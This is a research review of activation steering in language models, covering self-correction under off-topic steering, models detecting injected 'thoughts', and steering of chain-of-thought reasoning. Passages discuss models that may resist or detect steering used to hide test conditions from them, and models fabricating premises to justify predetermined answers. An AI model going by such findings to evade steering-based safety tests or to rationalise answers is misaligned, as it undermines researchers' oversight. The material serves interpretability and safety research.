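The team asked five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. At every generated token, they added the direction of one SAE latent unrelated to the question. For each question, they excluded the 100 latents most active in unsteered answers. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because models have more trouble recognising steering toward an abstract concept as off-topic.

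They then set the strength separately for each latent, because a single α would barely change the output for some latents and turn it into gibberish for others. They chose strengths at which the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average, whereas the models averaged 88 to 92 without steering.

Claude 4.5 Haiku acted as judge. It divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt for how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered topic. A new attempt counted only if the model explicitly started over. The main measure was

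ESR rate = share of answers with a restart × share of those whose last attempt beats the first

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and about half of the restarts improved the answer, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and had ESR rates below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. Llama 3.3 70B also had the most recoveries when four other models judged the answers.

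In one example, a model was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a latent for body positions. Its first attempt began with standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0. It then apologised and explained probability, scoring 75. The recovery was incomplete, since the second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

The gap between the 70B model and the others may come from how they were steered rather than from their size. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth, because that layer gave better text and clearer recoveries, and steered the smaller models at 48% to 62%. Earlier steering leaves more layers in which the model can respond. The latents for the 70B model also came from layer 50, although the team added them at layer 33. That mismatch doesn't explain the recoveries themselves, since vectors made from Wikipedia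 articles at the steering layer gave a similar ESR rate, 3.6% of 278 answers.

In a test of ten steering strengths on the 70B model, restarts and successful recoveries were both most common at an intermediate strength, slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive. The position of the peak is uncertain because the highest ESR rate in this test was 1.0% of about 226 answers, or roughly two answers. Rates were lower than in the main experiment because every latent received the same strength.

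### Noticing the error and staying on topic

A model may restart its answer because it detects the steering in its activations, or because it responds to its own irrelevant text as it would to anyone's mistake. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers and had the model continue them with steering off.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% of cases after a 500-character opening and in 11% to 13.5% after longer ones. About 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When steered throughout, the model restarted in 2–3% of its answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

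Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector. Steering also seems to hinder recovery. The difference in restart rates is partly a selection effect, because the team needed long off-topic openings and so excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. Selection is a less likely explanation for the difference in success rates, which were 95% without steering and 50% with it.

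A second experiment asked how the model stays on topic after a restart, when every new token still gets the same push. For 447 successful recoveries, the team compared three kinds of steered text, using a simpler relevance score:

| Text scored | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of a clean, on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

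A clean opening as long as the passage after the correction raised the score by about 22 points, so recent relevant text helps a model stay on topic under steering. The model's own corrected text scored about 46 points above the baseline, so recent relevant text explains only about half of the improvement.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. An explicit "that's not right" may be stronger context than ordinary relevant text. Self-correction may activate other mechanisms in the model, or the model may use the steering signal to identify what to avoid.

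Selection could also explain some of the gap. An answer counted as ESR only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, so the 54.5 is an average over successes. The other two scores come from new answers that were included whether or not they succeeded. A fairer test would cut each answer just after the words of correction and generate several new steered continuations. If these averaged close to 30, the apparent resistance would come mostly from counting only successes.

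### Changing the rate of recovery

The team also looked for parts of the 70B model that contribute to recovery. They compared activations on correct question-and-answer pairs with activations on shuffled pairs, where each answer belonged to a different question. They found 26 latents that responded differently to the two.

Setting these latents to zero during steering reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5% and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Setting random latents with similar activity to zero gave an ESR rate of 4.2%, so the reduction was specific to the chosen set.

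It is much less clear what the 26 latents do. They were 4.4 times as active before a correction as in answers that needed none, which suggests that they detect irrelevant text. But only about half of them responded more strongly to mismatched answers than to matched ones. On 20 new questions, removing either this group or the remaining latents alone lowered the ESR rate. This is weak evidence, because there were only 12 recoveries in 239 answers normally and 7 to 9 after removal.

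A written instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped with or without the instruction, so the ESR rate rose because the model restarted more often. Even with the instruction, about 85% of answers had no successful recovery.

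Fine-tuning gave a similar result in Llama 3.1 8B. The training examples began off-topic, acknowledged the error and then answered properly. The team trained the model only on the acknowledgement and the answer, so that it wouldn't learn to go off-topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of successful restarts didn't change. The training examples involved no steering, so the model wasn't trained to stay on topic while being steered. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that training with steering on might work better.

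### Compensation inside the network

ESR measures only recoveries that are explicit in the model's output. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that also looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average recovery score of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that this judge had scored 8 or higher. The rate of recovery that isn't explicit is therefore unknown.

Other work has found that layers can compensate for one another while the model processes a single token, without any correction appearing in the text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with the same layer's output from an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer, partly offsetting the effect of the replacement.

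The name suggests a reaction to damage, but later work found a simpler explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of an internal signal that carried much of the verdict. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it was neutral, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite verdict. They modelled the contribution of a later neuron or direction r as

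E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is its contribution when the signal is neutral. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. The neuron works against the correct verdict at λ = 1, with a contribution of −2. At λ = 0 its contribution is +1, and at λ = −1 it is +4. Someone who saw only the result of removing the signal would think that the neuron had stepped in to help. In fact it followed the same rule throughout, and its opposition shrank along with the signal it opposed.

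Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. If the directions with negative slopes also oppose signals that steering strengthens, they will counteract part of any steering without any mechanism for detecting it. The response was linear only for λ between −1 and 1. It levelled off below −1, so strong enough steering might overcome this opposition.

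Neighbouring layers show a similar opposition in ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. At larger multiples, the next layer's ability to correct began to decline.

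In some directions, the next layer cancels the previous layer's contribution by adding about −1 times that contribution, while in others it adds about 0.5 times, increasing it by half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large strengths because it has to overcome these corrections, and that vectors in uncorrected directions might work better, but they didn't test steering vectors. The corrections also became slightly more frequent later in a document, by about one per token for every 1,000 tokens of context, which could matter for steering in long outputs.

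*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes a direct case of a diffusion language model, which refines text over repeated denoising steps, compensating for steering. The paper used probes to track the model's internal signal of time after steering that signal at layer 6. By the last layers, the signal had returned almost to its normal value, except when the steering target was extreme. The effect of steering can therefore fade before it reaches the output, but this is a different kind of model and an unusual signal to steer.

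### Steering and model size

If larger models have more layers that can correct a push, steering might weaken as models grow. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported such a decline for refusal. They steered Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two-option questions and fitted this curve to the largest effect in each:

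effect = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models, and a curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to three points says little about other sizes. Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models "drowns out" the vector, but they didn't test this.

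They also set the vector's length from the differences between example activations, without scaling it to the residual stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows that this can be misleading. With unscaled vectors and a fixed layer, steering seemed to get stronger as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers switched to relative strength and chose both the strength and the layer on separate concepts, they found no clear trend (an estimated change of +0.31 per doubling of size, 95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). Steering still had a clear effect in five larger models, including Llama 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

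That study measured next-token probabilities, so it couldn't detect a recovery later in the text. *Steering the Language Axis* tested generated text and reports complete control of the output language in larger models from four families, with at least one combination of layer and strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little change after 2.8 billion. The decline that Ali and colleagues found may be real for refusal in Llama 2, but it doesn't hold across all models and behaviors.

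### Models that report being steered

A model might resist steering better if it could tell that someone was steering it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability in Claude models. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one, while steering it with a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry".

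When steered at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected a thought and correctly named it in about 20% of trials. It had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. In 100 trials without steering, it never claimed to detect anything. The same steering vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a simple bias towards agreement.

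As with ESR, the model detected steering best at intermediate strengths. Under weak steering it usually denied detecting anything. Under strong steering it became absorbed in the concept or wrote garbled text, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". Sometimes the model noticed only after the concept had appeared in its output, as when it described its state as "my typical amphitheaters" and then added "wait, that's odd". This looks much like an ESR restart, and the model may have noticed by reading its own words. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected steering best, but among the other models, more capable ones weren't consistently better.

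*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study on open models, supports part of this result. It traces Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected vectors to two groups of features. Many features just after the steered layer respond to an injected vector, and together they suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". The pretrained model couldn't distinguish steered trials from normal ones. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this ability appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

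Models may also detect more than they report. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model wrote nothing while steering was on, so it could detect the earlier steering only through the cache. The model rarely reported the steering in its answers, but its middle layers showed signs of detection. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, an accurate explanation in the prompt raised reported detection in this experiment from 0.3% to 39.9%.

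Models' reports about being steered can be inaccurate. Across 821 concepts, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could often tell that something was unusual but named the wrong concept. Steering also made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore rejects the yes-or-no test for small models.

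Detection doesn't necessarily help a model resist. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report injected concepts, then steered them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions:

| Model | Detection after training | Wrong answer before training | Wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
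| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

The wrong-answer columns show how often each model gave the wrong answer that steering favoured. Every model became easier to steer after training, partly because the untrained models often gave incoherent answers at high strengths. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave the steered answer more often.

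The training also cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%, so its weaker resistance may come from lost knowledge. The experiment shows that a model can learn to report steering without learning to counteract it, but it doesn't show that detection makes models more vulnerable.

### The argument that steering will stop working

Based on these findings, the essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns that steering could become harder as models improve. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover, but not so strong that the text breaks down. As models get better at understanding what they have written, they should recover from stronger steering, so the range of usable strengths would narrow and might eventually disappear. This would matter for safety testing, where researchers use steering to stop models from recognising that they are in a test.

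The essay reports an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models of different sizes into calling the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in one sentence. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no steering strength worked. On two more factual questions, tried on the three smallest models, the range of strengths that worked was also narrower in larger models.

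This is a small test with a crude vector. Hao and colleagues found that a vector from a single pair does far more damage than one from many pairs, so a better vector might have kept the larger Gemma models coherent for longer. Gemma is also an unusual family to generalise from, because Gemma 3 4B collapsed so easily in Liu's tests. The coding test had only five questions.

Commenters on the essay objected that steering methods can improve along with models. The author agreed that more sophisticated methods might stay effective for longer, but replied that safety would then depend on continually finding new methods. The author thinks that false statements about well-known facts are especially hard to induce, and that larger models may store facts more redundantly. This redundancy could counteract steering even if the model doesn't detect it, much as in the Hydra effect.

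The evidence so far doesn't show that self-correction is making steering ineffective. Llama 3.3 70B successfully restarted in only 3.8% of steered answers, and in 14.8% when the prompt asked it to watch for errors. Models with up to 72 billion parameters still respond to steering when researchers choose the layer and strength carefully. Even Opus 4.1, which along with Opus 4 was best at detecting injected concepts, lost its train of thought under strong steering.

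But we can't tell from these results how more capable models will behave. The largest open models tested are well behind the strongest current systems, and much of the research on model size used short outputs, which give a model little time to recover. Training may also matter more than size. Llama 3.3 70B had no special training in self-correction, whereas reasoning models learn to backtrack during ordinary problem-solving. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models.

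## Steering inside long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) gave the 30 competition problems of AIME 2026 to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. The models wrote between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens per problem on average. Steering a response of that length from start to finish takes as many edits as steering 40 or more chat replies of 300 tokens.

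A long chain of reasoning gives damage from steering more time to build up, but it also gives the model more chance to correct mistakes, much as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did under off-topic steering. A model can also settle on its answer long before it stops writing. Across five benchmarks, 84–89% of the chains that Cheng and colleagues collected contained only one distinct answer, which the model stated five to nine times on average. Steering late in such a chain may change how long the model keeps checking its answer without changing the answer.

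### Starting the reasoning with one edit

Timing matters most in models that would not otherwise reason. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* told chat models to answer GSM8K arithmetic problems without explanation, then steered one to ten SAE latents at the first generation step only.

They found the latents by comparing activations under the direct prompt with activations under a step-by-step prompt, then kept those that helped when steered. To avoid adding the autoencoder's reconstruction errors to the model, they decoded the latents twice, with and without the change, and added only the difference to the residual stream. Accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets, was:

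| Model | Direct answer | Direct, steered at first step | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 36.8% (66) | 74.8% (651) | 77.4% (694) |

In one Llama 3.1 8B example, the most likely first tokens without steering were answers or parts of answers, such as "$" and "16". With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", which usually opens a worked solution. Once the model has written "Let", the word itself makes further explanation more likely.

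Steering a single latent quickly lost its effect when the edit came later, while the effect of steering ten faded gradually. This is partly because an unsteered direct answer is often only a few tokens long, so a late edit can arrive after the model has written its numerical answer. The researchers suggest that one latent can trigger reasoning but several are needed to sustain it. Steering ten latents may also make a larger total change to the activations, which could keep late edits effective for longer.

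These results concern the switch from a short answer to a worked one, and they are little evidence about timing inside a chain of 10,000 tokens. Even in the step-by-step baseline, a length limit probably cut off most of Qwen3 4B's answers to the science questions of GPQA Diamond. They averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, and the model scored 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The R1 Distill model, which averaged over 3,500 tokens on the same questions, improved from 34.3% to 41.4% with steering and to 42.9% with the step-by-step prompt.

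However, longer text does not always mean better reasoning. When the researchers suppressed 25 of the latents throughout the prompt and the step-by-step answer, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though its answers grew from 421 to 479 tokens.

### Making the reasoning shorter

Trained reasoning models often have the opposite problem and keep checking an answer they already have. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steer these models towards shorter reasoning. They collected two solutions to each of 50 problems, a long one from the model they wanted to steer and a short one from GPT-4o, which they told to rely on mathematics and use little English. For one sum of three polynomials, the long solution was 603 tokens and the short one was 251.

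They ran the short and long solutions through the target model and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The steering vector is the mean for the short solutions minus the mean for the long ones, and they added it at every generated token. Since GPT-4o wrote all the short solutions, the vector may also contain differences in style unrelated to length.

To choose α, they limit how far steering can move the next-token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsteered and steered probabilities must not exceed ε, which they set to 0.001. Their formula needs two quantities:

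- a, the length of the change in the token scores for each unit of α, when α is small
- L, a limit on how fast that rate can change as α grows

The change in the scores then has length at most αa + ½Lα², and the divergence is at most a quarter of its square. To find the largest safe α, they solve

x³ + x² = 4εL²/a⁴

and compute

α_max = (1 − x/4) · (a/L) · x

The factor 1 − x/4 is a safety margin. For example, with a = 1 and L = 2, x is about 0.12 and α_max is about 0.058. If the scores changed at a constant rate, the limit would be 0.063.

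At the limit, steering changes the odds between any two candidate tokens by about 9% at most, so large savings have to come from many small changes. The limit applies to each prediction separately, so divergences of 0.001 can add up to 3 over 3,000 tokens, enough to produce a very different text. The formula leaves out the altered cache entries of earlier tokens, which can move the probabilities further.

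The bound that Azizi and colleagues call provable holds only if a and L are large enough for the token. They use the median of a over 50 calibration activations and the 95th percentile for L. Where a is twice the median, the divergence can reach about four times the intended limit.

Steering still shortened the reasoning of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, by 50.7% on MATH-500 and 45.7% on GSM8K. It shortened R1 Distill Llama 8B's reasoning on GSM8K by 67.4%, while accuracy rose by 0.2 points. However, the paper elsewhere gives 61.2% as the largest saving for this model, so the exact figure is uncertain. On MATH-500, the same model finished 2.73 times as fast with steering.

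QwQ's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. Azizi and colleagues found that its longest responses either ran out of tokens or kept switching between approaches, so some of the benefit may come from finishing within the token limit. The results show that much of the text was unnecessary on these problems, but GSM8K and MATH-500 are easier than the problems where reasoning models most need long responses.

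### A direction for confidence

Cheng and colleagues looked for a signal inside the model that determines whether it stops or keeps checking. They focused on answer proposals, sentences in which the model states an answer and could plausibly end its reasoning. The next word was a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" more than half the time after earlier proposals, but at most 2% of the time after the last one.

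At each proposal, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The difference between the mean activations for 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence ratings gave a confidence vector. For comparison, they built a commitment vector by subtracting the activations at earlier proposals from those at final proposals. They scaled both vectors so that α equals the relative strength.

The confidence and commitment vectors were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.03, yet steering with either could make backtracking more or less likely. Only the confidence vector strongly changed the model's stated confidence. Going from negative to positive steering moved the rating by 4.3 to 6.1 points with the confidence vector and by 0.6 to 1.2 points with the commitment vector.

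The researchers then resumed generation after 500 proposals per model and kept steering on until the end, with up to 32,768 tokens available. They report the strengths that worked best in each direction. In the table, the changes in tokens and proposals are averages for proposals in the middle of a chain, while the change in accuracy, in percentage points, also includes final proposals:

| Model | Strength of confidence steering | Change in tokens | Change in later proposals | Change in accuracy |
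|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

The losses in accuracy are small partly because the researchers looked for settings that kept accuracy close to normal. Other settings did severe damage. For Qwen3, a strength of +0.5 lowered accuracy by 3 points, but −0.5 lowered it by 41 points and added over 14,000 tokens to the average answer.

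The direction of the vector mattered as much as its strength. OLMo tolerated the confidence vector at 0.75, but at the same strength the commitment vector, which was meant to make the model stop, lowered its accuracy by 68 points and made its answers about 20,000 tokens longer. At high strength, most of the steered chains evidently continued towards the token limit.

### Recovering from wrong answers and keeping right ones

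Average accuracy can hide two opposite changes. A more confident model should abandon fewer correct answers, but it should also correct fewer wrong ones. To separate these, Cheng and colleagues picked out wrong proposals on problems that the model had solved at least once, and correct proposals on problems that it had also got wrong. At the strengths in the previous table, the results were:

| Outcome | Model | Less confident | Unsteered | More confident |
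|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from a wrong answer | OLMo 3 32B | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| | Qwen3 32B | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| | R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| Keeps a correct answer | OLMo 3 32B | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| | Qwen3 32B | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| | R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 87% | 91% | 94% |

Both effects mostly go in the expected direction, but they are small. Each row is based on 40 to 68 proposals with four continuations each, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. Across the three models combined, extra confidence lowered recoveries from 121 to 97 out of 744 and raised the number of correct answers kept from 594 to 607 out of 652.

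Making a model less confident corrects few mistakes for the extra tokens it uses. It added about 2,500 tokens to the average continuation from the middle of a chain, while recovery rose by only about two points and a similar share of correct answers was lost. Without steering, the models ended with the same wrong answer in 72% to 80% of the cases chosen for the recovery test, so much of the apparent checking in these chains doesn't lead to a correction.

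### Starting after 5,000 tokens

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the answer proposals will appear. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested a weak confidence vector, at a relative strength of 0.1, without using the proposals to decide when to steer. They either steered from the first generated token or waited until the model had written 5,000 tokens. The average changes over five benchmarks were:

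| Model | Accuracy, steered from the start | Length, steered from the start | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens | Length, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | −2.3 points | −15.2% | −0.7 points | −7.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.4 points | −8.4% | +0.4 points | −3.0% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | −1.2 points | −20.0% | −0.7 points | −10.4% |

Delaying steering roughly halved the savings and seemed to protect accuracy. The researchers suggest that early confidence makes the model commit to a poor approach at steps where it should reconsider. On average, the only statistically clear accuracy loss was OLMo's under immediate steering (95% interval −4.3 to −0.5 points). On OMEGA-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, R1 Distill also lost accuracy when steered from the start (−7.8 to −2.1 points), but showed no clear loss with the delay (−3.8 to +2.0).

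These averages include many chains that ended before 5,000 tokens and so received no delayed steering. AIME is a better test of timing because its chains are much longer. OLMo's score there fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with immediate steering and to 79.2% with delayed steering. R1 Distill, however, did worse with the delay, as its score fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with immediate steering and to 58.3% with delayed steering. Each score comes from only 120 answers, so neither pattern is reliable.

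The AIME results also suggest that the savings depend on how much of the chain is steered. For OLMo, delayed steering covered about two thirds of an average chain and saved 938 tokens, 64% of the 1,460 saved by steering throughout. For R1 Distill, delayed steering saved 56% as much as steering throughout, but Qwen3 saved slightly more with the delay. Early steering was therefore not especially effective at shortening these chains, unlike the first-step edit that started reasoning in chat models.

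### Answers formed before the reasoning

If a model already has an answer when it starts to reason, steering may change that answer first and the explanation afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a short chain of thought, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

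The researchers took activations at the last prompt token, before any reasoning, and built a difference-of-means direction between questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". They then tested whether this direction predicted the model's answers to new questions. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction scored above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social norms, and 0.81 to 0.96 on sport. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

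Cox and colleagues then added the direction at every token after the prompt to try to flip the model's correct answers. This often worked, and it always changed more answers than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to the direction. The effect of the random vectors generally levelled off near 50%, as we would expect if they reduced the model to guessing between two options.

The steered explanations failed in different ways. In one, a model asserted that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then used this to justify its new answer about sport. In another, Gemma 2 2B repeated the true premise that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In a random sample of 200 explanations, GPT-5 mini found 47 that invented false premises to support the answer, 40 whose true premises did not support it, and 108 with both problems. It labelled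 the other five sound, apparently by mistake.

Cox and colleagues argue that a model that invents premises can still reason, but is doing so toward a predetermined answer. The Messi example fits this well, but more than half of the sample had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Such cases became more common as steering grew stronger, so general damage probably caused part of the effect. The labels are also uncertain, because the judge gave the same one on a second try in only 81.5% of cases.

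The result did not carry over to a reasoning model. In GPT-OSS 20B, the prompt activations predicted the answer much less well on every task except anachronisms, where AUC was still above 0.9. Even on that task, steering changed hardly any more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that training made the model depend more on its written reasoning. This is still a hypothesis, since they tested only one reasoning model and one type of vector, but steering results from short chains of thought may not hold in models trained to reason at length.

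### Changing the written reasoning

Another way to find out whether the reasoning matters is to edit the text and leave the activations alone. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer. The model then gave its final answer. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

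| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

On the anachronisms task, the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach their answer, but they usually followed it when it was wrong, recovering in only about a third of cases. A model can therefore have an answer before it starts reasoning and still abandon it when the reasoning is incorrect.

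Cox and colleagues read the removal test as evidence that the model forms its answer before reasoning. The results fit that account for social norms, but less well for logical deduction, where the activations before the reasoning predicted the answer much less well, yet removing the reasoning changed only 6% of answers. The models may have worked out the answer when they had to give it. The test shows that a model can answer without the reasoning text, but it doesn't show when the model reached its answer.

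Cheng and colleagues compared a text edit directly with an activation edit. They chose proposals that the model was about to question and either added a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the answer, or steered a single token with the confidence vector at a relative strength of 1. They measured the chance of a backtracking word coming next and how often the model finished reasoning within 128 tokens. The changes, in percentage points, were:

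| Model | Backtracking, sentence added | Backtracking, one token steered | Finished, sentence added | Finished, one token steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | −2.7 | −47.9 | +15.9 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | −13.9 | −70.3 | +27.3 | +15.6 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | −31.0 | −70.8 | +44.2 | +26.2 |

Steering was far better at preventing an immediate "Wait", but the added sentence more often led the model to stop. Steering acts most strongly on the next word, and the model can still start checking one sentence later, while the added sentence stays in the context as ordinary text. Replacing the original proposal with a confident one worked less well than adding a sentence, perhaps because stating the answer twice is a sign that the reasoning is nearly over.

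### Steering the thinking without the answer

Cox and colleagues steered both the reasoning and the final answer, so the flipped answers could come from a direct push towards "yes" or "no" at the end. That would also explain why some conclusions contradicted the reasoning before them. The researchers suggest turning steering off just before the final-answer phrase.

This kind of thinking-only steering can change the answer only through the reasoning text or its cache entries. Steering only the answer would measure the direct effect. If steering both worked much better than steering either alone, that would suggest the model needs both biased reasoning and continued steering to follow that reasoning in its answer. Rebuilding the cache without steering before the answer begins would separate the effect of the text from that of the steered cache entries.

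Thinking may strengthen the effect of steering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in models as they made decisions, such as choosing between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100. They found that steering often changed little beyond the style of the text unless the model could think first. With thinking on, steering Qwen3 4B towards fear made it more reluctant to gamble, though it still responded to the expected payoff. When a prompt described mild fear instead of steering being used, the model never gambled.

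The two methods also led to different reasoning. The prompted model calmly discussed how a frightened person should choose, while the steered model wrote in a frightened tone. Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets the model justify the emotion it has been given. But thinking also makes the unsteered model much more consistent and more likely to choose the option with the higher expected value. Comparing results with thinking on and off therefore mixes two changes and can't show whether the steered thinking or the steered answer caused the shift.

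### When the model's sense of progress is no use for steering

Several of these vectors change how much a model reasons. A vector that made the reasoning correct would be more valuable, and Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for one systematically in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. Their task, ChainSearch, is a version of the Countdown numbers game, in which the player is given six numbers and must combine some of them with arithmetic to reach a target.

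Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. A model might start with 6 × 75 = 450, then write BACK to undo that step and restore the earlier numbers. It can then reach the target with 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. Some calculations lead to a dead end, where no sequence of legal moves reaches the target and the model has to go back. A computer can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers can tell when the reasoning has gone wrong, which is rarely possible with ordinary chains of thought.

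They trained a model to play the game with only 3 million parameters, so they could examine every attention head, MLP and layer at many points in the reasoning. From early on, simple classifiers on its activations predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUC reached about 0.94 by the end. At the attention heads, the directions also stayed fairly stable from one step to the next. By the usual standards, the model had a clear internal signal of whether it was on track.

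The team used this signal to build two kinds of steering vectors, one from the classifiers and one from differences of means. They trained a third kind directly to make correct final answers more likely. They chose promising settings on validation problems, then compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 256 test problems.

None of the methods gave a consistent improvement. In the main tests on attention heads, the best settings corrected five answers, but the difference-of-means vector also spoiled four others and the directly trained vector spoiled three. When the researchers steered all 22 attention heads with the classifier vectors, three answers improved and seven got worse. Reversing the vectors, choosing other heads and steering other parts of the model did not help.

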